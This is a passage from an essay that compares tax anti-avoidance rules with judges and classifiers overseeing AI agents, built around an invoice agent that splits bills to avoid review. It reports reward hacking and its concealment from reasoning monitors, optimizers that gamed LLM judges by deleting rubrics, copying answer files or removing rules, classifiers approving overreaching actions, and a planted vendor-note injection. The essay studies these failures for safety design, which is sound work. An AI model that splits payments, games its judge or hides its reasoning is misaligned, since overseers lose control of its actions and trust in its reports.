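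Taxpayers also have to apply the rule to themselves. HMRC (2021) states in its guidance on procedure that they must make the adjustment in their own tax returns even if they have received no notice and the panel has given no opinion. Someone who files a return that depends on an abusive scheme has therefore already broken the rule, whether or not HMRC finds out.

Whether the panel is independent depends on which bias one fears. The panel's official page, *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*, describes it as independent and states that HMRC's commissioners appoint its members. When the first members took office, critics feared they would favour taxpayers. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that members from private practice and the tax departments of big business would tolerate more avoidance than the public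 does.

### Thirty opinions, one for the taxpayer

That prediction looks wrong so far. The panel's first published opinion, in August 2017, concerned an employer that bought gold bullion for two key employees to exploit a gap in the rules on disguised pay. Parliament later closed the gap, but the employer had already acted, so HMRC relied on the general rule. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the panel found it "inconceivable" that Parliament would have anticipated the tax result. Here the general rule covered the time between when the gap was found and when it was closed, which is probably the easiest thing for any backstop to do.

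HMRC won every published case for the next five years. Stein (2022), in *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour*, counted twenty opinions for HMRC before the first for a taxpayer. By the end of August 2026, about 30 opinions had been published, at least 27 for HMRC and one for a taxpayer.

The exception, HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022*, involved a director who owed money to a company. UK law can charge the company tax on such a loan until the borrower repays it. New loans from other companies in the group cleared the director's account, so the charge had nothing to apply to. According to Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer*, the panel accepted that these were tax arrangements and might reveal a gap in the legislation, but it found no contrived or abnormal steps. The new loans could still trigger a tax charge, and no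 value had escaped income tax. The opinion shows that the panel will allow someone to benefit from a gap in the rules if this doesn't defeat their purpose.

A record of 27 to one does not establish that the panel is accurate, or that it favors the authority. HMRC chooses which cases to refer, and it has good reason to choose those it expects to win. The published cases are also very similar. Tax Adviser found that at least 80% of the first 19 concerned contrived employment schemes, many of them designed to let owner-directors take money out of their companies tax free. These cases fall within what Hart called the core of the rule, so they give taxpayers little guidance on borderline cases. The published record may also be incomplete, because HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017), the page that collects the opinions, includes only those that HMRC can anonymize.

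A single panel opinion can cover hundreds of taxpayers because promoters sell the same scheme to hundreds of clients. By the end of the 2020–21 tax year, HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices applying panel opinions to particular taxpayers, roughly 200 for each opinion published by then. An AI developer could reuse verdicts in a similar way when many copies of an agent discover the same trick. Someone would still have to decide whether each new case was equivalent to the old one, and an error in the original verdict would spread to every case that relied on it.

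The panel also focuses on the purpose of the legislation. In an opinion published in February 2022, it wrote that it was "not concerned with the detailed technical provisions of the legislation", which it left to HMRC and the taxpayer. It looked instead for the principle, which in that case was that value passing from a company to a director should be taxed. A backstop benefits from this division of work. If the company's judge spends its time rechecking whether each transfer is under $10,000, it repeats what the verifier has already proved and may overlook the split.

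### Canada's stronger rule

Canada's Parliament thought its backstop against tax avoidance was too weak and strengthened it in 2024. The backstop, section 245 of the Income Tax Act, applies if there is a tax benefit, the benefit comes from an avoidance transaction, and the transaction misuses or abuses the provisions the taxpayer relied on. The amendments kept this three-part structure but made cases easier for the government to win and increased what taxpayers pay when they lose.

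| | Before 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance transaction | One without a genuine non-tax purpose as its primary purpose | One with a tax benefit as one of its main purposes |
| Lack of economic substance | Courts could consider it | If significant, it tends to indicate abuse |
| Penalty | None under this rule | Generally 25% of the tax benefit, with an exception for disclosed transactions |
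| Time to reassess | The normal period | Three more years, unless the taxpayer disclosed the transaction |

Planners could pass the old purpose test by finding a business reason large enough to count as the primary one. An invoice agent could make a similar case for splitting a bill if smaller payments cleared faster. Under the new wording, a business reason isn't enough if avoiding tax was also a main purpose.

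The lack of a penalty under the old rule also mattered. If the authority cancelled an advantage, the taxpayer owed the tax that had been due all along, plus interest and professional fees, so trying a scheme cost little more than not trying it. The exceptions for disclosure give taxpayers a reason to bring more doubtful transactions to the judge's attention. The UK has no such incentive in its double reasonableness test, though its duty of self-assessment has a similar effect.

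Canada's earlier rule could still defeat careful planning. In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), a company had large losses it could no longer use. The law cancels such losses when someone acquires control of a company, and control normally means enough votes to elect the board. An investor took most of the company's equity but less than half of its votes, and used a contract to obtain much of the power a majority would have given. The Supreme Court held that this abused the restriction on losses. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test of control and the court should not replace it with a vaguer one.

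### Do these rules reduce avoidance?

Panel opinions and court judgments can't directly show whether the rule deters schemes, because a scheme that nobody sells never reaches a panel or a court. Comparing similar taxpayers with and without the rule would help, but a national rule usually takes effect for everyone at once, often alongside other changes to tax law.

Tax Adviser reports that the number of published opinions in the UK fell from six in 2019–20 to two in 2020–21. The count alone doesn't explain the fall. Advisers may have stopped selling abusive schemes, HMRC may have referred fewer cases, or the pandemic may have slowed everyone down. Tax Adviser says the appetite for tax risk is lower than ever, but also suggests that HMRC may not use the rule enough.

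The same kinds of scheme keep coming before the panel. In HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 October 2024* (2025), the panel rejected a plan to reduce inheritance tax by buying shares in a company and giving them to an employee trust. It rejected a plan of the same description in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026) and, according to HMRC, a variant that used shares in an existing company on the same day. Disguised pay, the subject of the first opinion in 2017, appears again in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026). This repetition shows that the panel still sees such schemes despite the rule, but it doesn't prove that taxpayers ignored earlier opinions, because they may have entered into some of these arrangements long before the panel saw them. General rules plausibly deter a substantial amount of avoidance, but that claim rests mostly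 on the argument about incentives.

### The rule-of-law objection

People should be able to know what the law requires before they act, and officials should not decide afterward what someone owes. A general anti-avoidance rule seems to conflict with both principles. In a 2010 comparative article, Rebecca Prebble and John Prebble accepted that such rules are in tension with the rule of law but argued that the problem of avoidance, which precise rules alone don't solve, justifies them.

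Several points make this tension easier to accept. The uncertainty falls mainly on people who have chosen to work near the boundary, and the rule will never affect an employee with a salary and a savings account. The UK's version also protects taxpayers by resolving reasonable disagreement in their favour, placing the burden of proof on HMRC, and providing guidance with many examples of ordinary planning that the rule doesn't cover. Levmore observes that judges gradually turn vague standards into something closer to rules as they decide cases, although this doesn't help the first taxpayers to come before them.

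Côté's dissent is harder to answer. Legislatures sometimes draw a bright line because they want people to rely on it, and a judge who overrides the line in favor of a supposed purpose defeats that choice. The invoice company may face the same problem. If it set its limit at $10,000 because managers were too busy to look at anything smaller, a judge that sends them $3,000 payments to inspect is applying the wrong purpose. Although an AI agent has no claim to fair warning, the suppliers whose payments it handles do, and they may have planned around the published limit. The company can help by writing down why it adopted each constraint and which boundaries people may rely on.

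### When the tax code becomes code

Lawyers have traditionally found loopholes by reading the law. Sarah Lawsky, a legal scholar who works on translating tax statutes into code, argued in 2024 that formalizing tax law could make shelters easier to find. In the mixing bowl example, once a program can calculate the tax on contributions to a partnership, withdrawals from it and ordinary swaps, a second program can try sequences of these steps without any information about what partnerships are for. It can look for two sequences that leave people owning the same things but owing different amounts of tax.

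Legislators could run the same search on a draft bill and repair the gaps they find before anyone can exploit them. But they would have to find every serious gap, while a taxpayer needs only one. The search will also turn up many differences in tax that the legislature intended. Telling these apart from tax shelters requires a judgment about the law's purpose, so better formal tools may increase the need for the general rule.

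The constraints on a verified AI system are already machine-readable. An agent that can query the verifier can find out exactly what it will accept, with little effort and no legal fees. Weisbach's first-mover problem is therefore likely to be worse here than for a tax code that people still have to interpret.

### Where the comparison fails

A tax authority can judge late because money owed in one year can still be collected in another. The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 29 October 2024* (2024) records that HMRC referred the employee-trust scheme to the panel on May 31, 2024, and the opinion took about five months. The panel's *Report of the opinion Company C* (2026) shows that its July 2026 opinion on disguised pay took nearly as long after HMRC's referral on March 5. An invoice agent could make thousands of payments in that time. A judge this slow is useful for reviewing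 an agent's past behavior and settling policy, but it can't decide whether a payment should go out the same day.

The remedy in tax law is also unusually complete. When HMRC makes a just and reasonable adjustment, the public gets roughly the amount it should have had, perhaps with interest. Being able to collect the money later makes it reasonable to tolerate some false acceptances. If an AI agent publishes a customer's medical records or helps someone build a weapon, no adjustment undoes the harm. Designers who copy the tax model for such harms would be tolerating false acceptances they can't correct afterward.

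Penalties deter only those who care about being penalized. A taxpayer who could lose the whole advantage and pay a penalty of up to 60% on top has a reason to stay away from the boundary. An AI agent has no bank account of its own, and a fine after deployment affects its behavior only if someone retrains or reconfigures it in response. But the company that runs the agent and the developer that sells it do care about penalties. Tax law has extended penalties to parties in a similar position. The July 2026 opinion concerned a penalty for a company that HMRC believed had enabled others to use a scheme, rather than for the taxpayers who used it. A similar liability could give AI developers a reason to look for loopholes in their own constraints, if the harm comes to light and they can afford to pay for it.

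## How does a judge change what the optimizer does?

An optimizer is any process that searches for high-scoring behavior, such as training, repeated sampling or an agent's own planning. Suppose the company scores its invoice agent on how quickly it pays bills, and only the three formal constraints limit the agent. Splitting a $49,500 bill into five transfers of $9,900 gets it paid a day sooner than sending one payment that waits for a manager's review. The search therefore leads to the edge of what the verifier allows, with payments just under $10,000 and a daily total just under $50,000.

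An agent operating right at a limit isn't necessarily doing harm. If the limit marked the exact point at which payments became harmful, the best agent would go right up to it. But the limit on each transfer stands in for a manager's review, and an agent can avoid that review by splitting a bill. The judge that the company adds to catch such cases also changes which behavior scores highest, and the effect depends largely on how much a refusal lowers the agent's score.

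### Too cautious or not cautious enough

Legal scholars worked out the basic theory for people facing vague laws. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, argued that an uncertain standard can make people too cautious or not cautious enough. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, expressed the argument mathematically.

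One of their examples is a railroad whose trains throw sparks that may set nearby fields on fire. Let x be the level of risk the railroad takes, B(x) its benefit from that risk and L(x) the expected harm to the farmers. The best level for everyone, x*, is where a little more risk would add as much harm as benefit. Suppose a court makes the railroad pay for all the harm if x is above a legal limit. If the limit is x* and the railroad knows it, the railroad chooses exactly x*, because below the limit it owes nothing and gains by taking more risk, while above the limit the extra damages exceed the extra benefit.

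Now suppose the railroad doesn't know where the court will put the limit. Let F(x) be the chance that the limit turns out to be below x, which makes the railroad liable. Its expected payoff is B(x) − F(x)L(x). At x*, taking slightly more risk changes that payoff at the rate

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*),

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise. If the result is positive, the railroad takes too much risk, and if it is negative, too little. The first term is positive because the railroad may escape liability and so expects to pay for only part of any extra harm. The second is negative because extra risk makes the railroad more likely to have to pay for all the harm, including what would have happened at a lawful level.

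For example, suppose the expected harm at x* is 100, one more unit of risk adds 10, and the chance of liability is 30%. The railroad then expects to avoid paying for 7 of the added 10. If the extra unit also raises the chance of liability by 5 percentage points, the railroad expects to pay 5 more on the original 100. The net gain is 7 − 5 = 2, so it takes too much risk. If the chance rises by 10 points instead, the net is 7 − 10 = −3, and the railroad is too cautious. The chance rises more steeply when courts mostly agree on where the limit is. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, therefore concludes that the usual result is too much caution, unless courts' views vary a great deal.

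The penalty for a slight violation matters as much as the uncertainty. In the example, that penalty is 100, the whole harm at x*. Under Calfee and Craswell's formula, a penalty of 140 would produce the right behavior in the first case and 70 would in the second. If the penalty starts at zero and grows with the size of the violation, the second term disappears and uncertainty can only lead to too much risk-taking.

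Schwartz illustrates this with an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. Suppose the best height for a fence around a cricket ground is ten feet, but courts wrongly require eleven. If the owner is liable only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, the owner still builds a ten-foot fence, because the extra foot costs more than those injuries.

This is theory, and Schwartz stresses that there is little evidence about the errors courts make or how people respond to them. The theory also assumes that people care only about their average payoff, which describes few people well but is reasonable for an agent trained to maximize its average score.

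### Why a free veto never deters

A veto-only judge imposes no damages. It refuses the action, and the agent can do something else. Suppose the invoice agent has a large bill to pay. Splitting the bill is the risky plan, which scores 10 if the judge accepts it. Sending the bill to a manager is the safe plan, which always scores 6 because the payment goes out later. If the judge refuses the split, the agent can still send the bill to the manager. Let q be the chance that the judge accepts the split. Trying it then scores, on average,

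10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q.

This is more than 6 for any q above zero, so even if the judge is very accurate, the agent does better by trying the split first, unless the judge never accepts a split.

To deter the agent, a refusal has to cost it something. If each refusal takes c off the score, trying the split scores 10q + (1 − q)(6 − c), which is less than 6 only when

c > 4q / (1 − q).

| Chance that the judge accepts the split | Average score from trying it, if refusals are free | Cost of refusal needed to deter it |
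|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 17% | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 36 |

Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions in Anthropic's tests. At that rate, a modest penalty for each refusal is enough to stop the optimizer from splitting. At a 90% miss rate, the penalty has to be more than three times the best possible score, because one refusal has to outweigh nine successful splits.

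A veto that carries no penalty for the agent is still useful, since a judge that accepts 17% of splits stops the other 83%. But the agent keeps trying, so the company's protection against splitting depends entirely on the judge's accuracy.

False refusals make deterrence harder. Suppose the judge accepts half the splits but also wrongly refuses one safe plan in five, which a manager then approves. The safe plan now scores 6 − 0.2c on average. Trying the split first scores 8 − 0.6c, because an agent whose split is refused then submits the safe plan, which may also be refused. To deter the split, the penalty for each refusal, c, must therefore exceed 5 instead of 4. Schwartz describes the same effect in legal models where people choose only between complying and violating: acquitting the guilty and punishing the innocent both make violation relatively more attractive.

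Vagueness can help an applicant who needs permission in advance. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov model a firm that proposes a level of compliance between 0 and 1 to a cautious regulator. The regulator rejects any proposal below its standard and approves one above it with a probability equal to the margin. If the firm proposes 0.6 and the standard is 0.5, the chance of approval is 10%. If the standard is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, its average is still 0.5, but the chance of approval rises to 15%. The firm gains if the standard is lenient, and if the standard is above its proposal, the result is a rejection no matter how strict the standard is.

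The result reverses when the firm acts first and the authority pursues serious violations more often than slight ones. Vagueness then makes a serious violation more likely, and the firm gets no extra reward for exceeding the standard by a wide margin. Baker and Raskolnikov's result for advance permission depends on the regulator being cautious. If the regulator were equally likely to approve any proposal above its standard, more uncertainty could help or hurt the firm.

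These calculations assume that the agent does whatever scores highest, but a trained language model may decline to split a bill for other reasons. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An agent that seldom tries to split a bill needs less deterrence, but the calculations show what further training or search would reward.

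### Filtering actions or training on verdicts

A judge that only filters decides which of the agent's proposals run, and its verdicts never change the agent. If the company finishes training the agent before installing the judge, training can't have adapted the agent to that judge. A miss rate measured on the agent's proposals then remains informative as long as the proposals stay similar. The agent may still adapt within a task by trying something else after the judge rejects a proposal.

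When the judge's verdicts feed into training or selection, they reinforce whatever the judge accepts. The judge may accept a proposal because it is harmless, but also because it looks harmless, has a persuasive explanation, or omits a fact that would have worried the judge. The verdict is the same in each case, so training on verdicts alone can't distinguish between them.

The formal claim and the conditional claim both still hold, but the conditional claim's assumption about the judge becomes harder to satisfy because the optimizer searches for actions the judge accepts, including harmful ones. The judge's rare mistakes can then become common, as happens with tax schemes.

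Verdicts can influence training without anyone planning it. If the company runs its judge during training and rewards the agent for each payment that goes out, it rewards splits that the judge accepts. Choosing between finished agents has a similar effect. Suppose one agent splits 10% of large bills and the judge catches half of the splits. A second splits 20% but explains itself so well that the judge catches only a tenth of the splits. The judge then refuses 5% of the first agent's large bills and 2% of the second's. A company that picks the agent with fewer refusals would pick the second, even though it gets 18% of large bills past the manager, against 5% for the first.

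Training on verdicts can still do a lot of good. Behaving well is often the easiest way to get a judge's approval, and in those cases a judge that catches most splits will teach the agent to stop splitting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* says this is likely to fail when an optimizer can learn the reward signal and satisfying it is easier than meeting the real objective. The company can influence which is easier by choosing what to ask the agent for. An honest agent can provide the original bill with almost no effort, whereas asking for a persuasive explanation favors whichever agent writes best.

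Experiments show that optimizing against a learned judge can raise the judge's scores without improving what they are meant to measure. In 2023 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, a program that scores answers, as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model to score well on the smaller ones. At first both the smaller models' scores and the large model's score rose, so a developer who stopped there would have had good reason to trust the smaller models as judges. With further optimization, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score eventually fell.

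### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the kind of evidence that a judge relies on. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

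Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and produced no production model. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of getting a high score that the designers didn't intend. The 61% refers to how often the model used terms related to hacking. Over the same training, features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common.

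If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 of the 126 were silent, compared with 11 of the 100 at the start. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

Google also examined a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The comparison concerns what the model wrote, so it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

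A model's written reasoning is valuable because the alternatives are limited. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, calls it a promising way to monitor models and describes manual checks of agents' behavior as the only earlier general strategy. In one example, a model's reasoning revealed that it was hacking its reward when it was supposed to be repairing a code repository.

The invoice company could lose its evidence in the same way. Suppose the agent attaches a note to each payment, and the company lowers the agent's score whenever a note mentions splitting bills. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer splitting bills, or by still splitting them but not mentioning it, which keeps its payments just as fast. If it stops mentioning the splitting, the penalty has made a judge that reads the notes less accurate, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

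### Optimization in a working system

The fullest account here of optimization against a language-model judge is an engineer's field report, Vansh Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. It describes several months of running automated loops for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In each loop, one language model rewrites a prompt, another judges the results, and the loop keeps the version that scores best. The judge's verdicts select prompts rather than train a model, since the optimizer never changes a model's internal parameters.

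One early loop was supposed to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it measured success by how close the judge's ratings were to reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose without ratings, and the program that read its answers silently filled in a 3 for every category. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder.

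In another case, agents that were supposed to analyze contracts could read stored files containing the expected answers. They passed all 47 test cases, but only 68.1% in an environment without those files. Wahi noticed because the expected answer to one case was a punctuation mark that no sensible analysis would flag, so a perfect score was evidence of copying. Wahi has since deliberately planted such impossible cases in test sets.

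The first failure exploited a program that handled missing answers, and the second exploited access to files. Neither required anyone to mislead a judge. In a third, the optimizer added vocabulary that the judge favored to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's accuracy at finding defects didn't change. A company that tests only its judge would therefore miss some of the ways an optimizer can get a good verdict.

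Errors in the reference answers can also spread to the agent's instructions. A data-processing bug had labeled some contracts as compliant although they lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the loop counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The agent then reviewed every later contract without those rules, whereas in an ordinary test a few wrong labels would only have slightly distorted the results.

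### PROCTOR's divided roles

Wahi responded by designing PROCTOR, which divides these powers among several components. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts changes to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, judges the drafts. None of these models has tools. Only a coordinating agent can run tests and apply changes.

PROCTOR applies a proposed change only if it passes the mechanical checks and the Teacher accepts it. It then reruns the training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen. The mechanical checks are deterministic rules, not proofs. They limit how much a change may add, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces output in the right format. The Teacher judges what these checks can't, such as whether a new rule reflects general policy or is merely memorized from test cases.

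Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. In six of them, the final test against results caught a change that had passed the mechanical checks and the judge (the Teacher) but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The invoice company can't undo a payment as easily as PROCTOR restores an old prompt.

The 13 cases are weak evidence for the design as a whole. They include the deleted rubric, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught. The paper also doesn't report how many changes the Teacher accepted in total, so the six mistakes don't give a miss rate. All the models came from one family, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run.

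PROCTOR also creates some of the pressure it is meant to contain. If the Teacher rejects a change, the optimizer receives the objections and may revise the change, with at most three attempts. It keeps the earlier objections, so each new attempt starts with more information about this particular Teacher. A change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or it may only match the Teacher's preferences more closely. Wahi acknowledges this risk but does not measure how often it occurs.

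### Keeping the judge out of training

The simplest way to stop an agent from adapting to a judge is to keep the judge's verdicts out of training and selection. But then the agent learns nothing from them. It may keep proposing splits that training on the verdicts would have taught it to avoid, and the judge has to catch every one.

A company can train with one judge and deploy another, which protects it to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If both are versions of the same model with similar instructions, a split that gets past the first will often get past the second. A second judge offers more protection if it has different evidence, such as the supplier's own records when the first judge had only the agent's paperwork.

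Separate test cases alone can't show whether an optimizer has improved performance or only learned to satisfy its judge. In PROCTOR's largest test set, Wahi withheld 19 of 100 cases from the optimizer. Performance rose by 11.1 percentage points on the other 81 and by 10.5 on the 19, which is good evidence that the optimizer hadn't memorized cases. But a language model judged both groups, so both scores would also have risen if the optimizer had learned what that model scores highly.

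The held-out judge also has to stay separate from training over time. Suppose the company uses it every week to compare a new version of the agent with the old one, and keeps whichever version it rates higher. After a year, the judge has been used in 52 rounds of selection, which makes it part of the training process even though no verdict ever entered a reward calculation. The company can slow this down by using the judge rarely, or by using it only to stop a release and not to choose between candidates.

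### What to tell an agent after a refusal

An explanation helps an honest agent correct a mistake. If the judge explains that it refused a payment because the delivery note is missing, the agent can find the note and try again. Without an explanation, the agent might resubmit the same payment, give up on a legitimate bill or send everything to a manager.

The same explanation tells an optimizer what will satisfy the judge. After enough explanations, an agent may learn where the judge's threshold is. The vague standard then works like a precise limit again, and the agent goes right up to it, as it did when it faced only the verifier. Each informed attempt is also more likely to be accepted than the last, so refusal must carry a larger penalty to deter the agent.

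There is little reason to keep formal constraints secret, because the verifier enforces them whatever the agent knows. Unclear limits can lead to avoidable rejections. In PROCTOR, the shared instructions allowed up to three new examples per change, but the mechanical check rejected more than one, so an optimizer could follow its instructions exactly and still fail. Wahi attributes two of the 13 rejections to this mismatch.

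When the judge refuses a payment, the company can explain which purpose the payment appears to defeat and which evidence is missing, without revealing how the judge weighs that evidence or how close the payment came to acceptance. "The original bill is missing" helps an honest agent as much as a detailed score would. If the agent resubmits a payment after several refusals, the company could have a person review the transaction from the beginning, because the original judge's acceptance would now be weaker evidence that the payment is legitimate. Limits on repeated denials, like those in Claude Code and Codex, serve a similar purpose.

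### Making refusals costly

A penalty for being refused by the judge can deter an agent only if it affects what the optimizer maximizes, such as a training score. But lowering that score after a refusal also makes the judge's verdicts part of training.

That creates a conflict within the worked example. If the judge accepts a split with probability q and the penalty for refusal is c, trying the split scores 6 + 4q − (1 − q)c on average. Raising q from 0 to 1 adds 4 + c to the score, so a larger penalty gives the agent more to gain from persuading the judge. Suppose the judge accepts half of all splits and the company sets c at 4, just enough to make the agent indifferent. If the agent raises its chance of acceptance to 60%, trying the split scores 6.8, and the company would need a penalty above 6 to deter it. The company could keep raising the penalty while the agent keeps improving its case.

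High penalties also discourage harmless actions. If the judge wrongly refuses one in five unusual but honest payments and the penalty for each refusal is 6, the agent receives an average penalty of 1.2 for proposing such a payment. An agent trained this way may avoid unusual suppliers or send every large bill to a manager.

A penalty after an audit gives the agent a different incentive. Suppose refusals are free, but an auditor later discovers a share a of the splits that the judge accepted, and each discovery costs the agent K. Trying the split now scores

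6 + q(4 − aK)

on average. This is below 6 whenever K is greater than 4/a, however often the judge accepts splits. If the auditor finds half of them, a penalty above 8 is enough, and if the auditor finds a tenth, it has to exceed 40. An accepted split now loses the agent more than it gains, so persuading the judge no longer helps. Dividing by the chance of detection works here because the agent has only two plans. Calfee and Craswell show that when people can choose how far to go, the right fixed fine depends on how much each further step raises the chance of punishment.

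This arrangement moves the problem to the auditor, because the optimizer now adapts to the auditor too. It works best if the auditor has evidence that the agent can't influence. The company also has to withhold the agent's score until the audit is over, or training will reward the split before the auditor reaches a decision.

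## How reliable are human and model judges?

The conditional claim assumes that the judge never accepts a harmful action. Real judges sometimes accept one, so a company needs to know how often they do, and how often they refuse harmless actions. Both rates matter because a judge can lower either one by letting the other rise. Researchers have measured these rates for judges that work alone or behind deterministic rules, but not for judges that work behind a proof about a world model.

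### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published a direct comparison of human and model judges in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment where nothing dangerous could run. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

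The testers blocked the command 143 times, or in 13.6% of cases. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of those 116, so the commands that the classifier missed also tended to be hard for people.

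Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' low block rate, because even early in a session they let through about 83% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, or less careful because they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in this experiment, and a judge can block more dangerous commands by refusing more commands overall.

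A similar pattern appeared in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. However, a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose auto mode.

### Seeing the danger but misreading consent

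The 17% miss rate from Anthropic's earlier tests of the classifier is based on nine misses among only 52 overreaching actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. In the same tests, the false refusal rate was 0.4%, and the classifier's two stages together missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Later, outside testing and the hardening that followed cut the miss rate on an adversarial set of attacks from 12% to 7%.

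In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change and the agent tries to overwrite the change's history, the classifier identifies the overwriting as destructive but treats the request as permission. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved one similar action before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The judge reviewing the company's payments could fail in the same way if a manager wrote "get this supplier paid today" and the judge treated that as consent to split the bill.

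Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite error in Codex. They gave its reviewing model explicit limits and 84 actions that broke them. The reviewer rated the user's authorization as low for 76 of these. It blocked all 46 that it also considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually citing small or reversible effects. A judge's instructions therefore have to state whether a lack of authorization is enough reason to block an action.

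### Limits that nobody stated

The same researchers tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and a similar product, Qwen Code, on tasks such as deleting old experiment files. The requests often left out whose files the agent could delete. Under these requests, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-bounds actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

These figures are poor partly because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%. False refusals also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. When the agents each repeated 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed a forbidden action.

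The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, and the added rules came from its answer key, so the improvement is close to a best case. Still, a judge's miss rate depends partly on its instructions. This is a problem for a backstop, which exists to catch harms that nobody wrote down. The invoice company can't list every kind of splitting, but it can tell the judge that the $10,000 limit exists so that a manager sees large payments.

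### What the judge sees

People also miss harms because the request in front of them doesn't contain the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

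Eighty volunteers judged such requests, 20 with each of four displays. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests when shown a short description of the action, 43.3% when shown its exact details, and 32.5% when shown the user's original instructions with a full log of earlier steps. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but summarized the action's overall consequence, and volunteers using it approved 24.2%.

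The median decision took 33 seconds with the summary, twice as long as with the short description, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. With so few volunteers, the summary's advantage over the log is uncertain. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either display.

Ordinary permission prompts often resemble the weakest display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

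More information can also make a judge worse. Auto mode hides the agent's messages from the classifier because an agent could argue that a user had implicitly agreed to something. When Anthropic included those messages and the outputs of the agent's tools, the classifier missed more overreaching actions. A version that saw only the agent's actions missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so auto mode also shows the classifier the user's messages.

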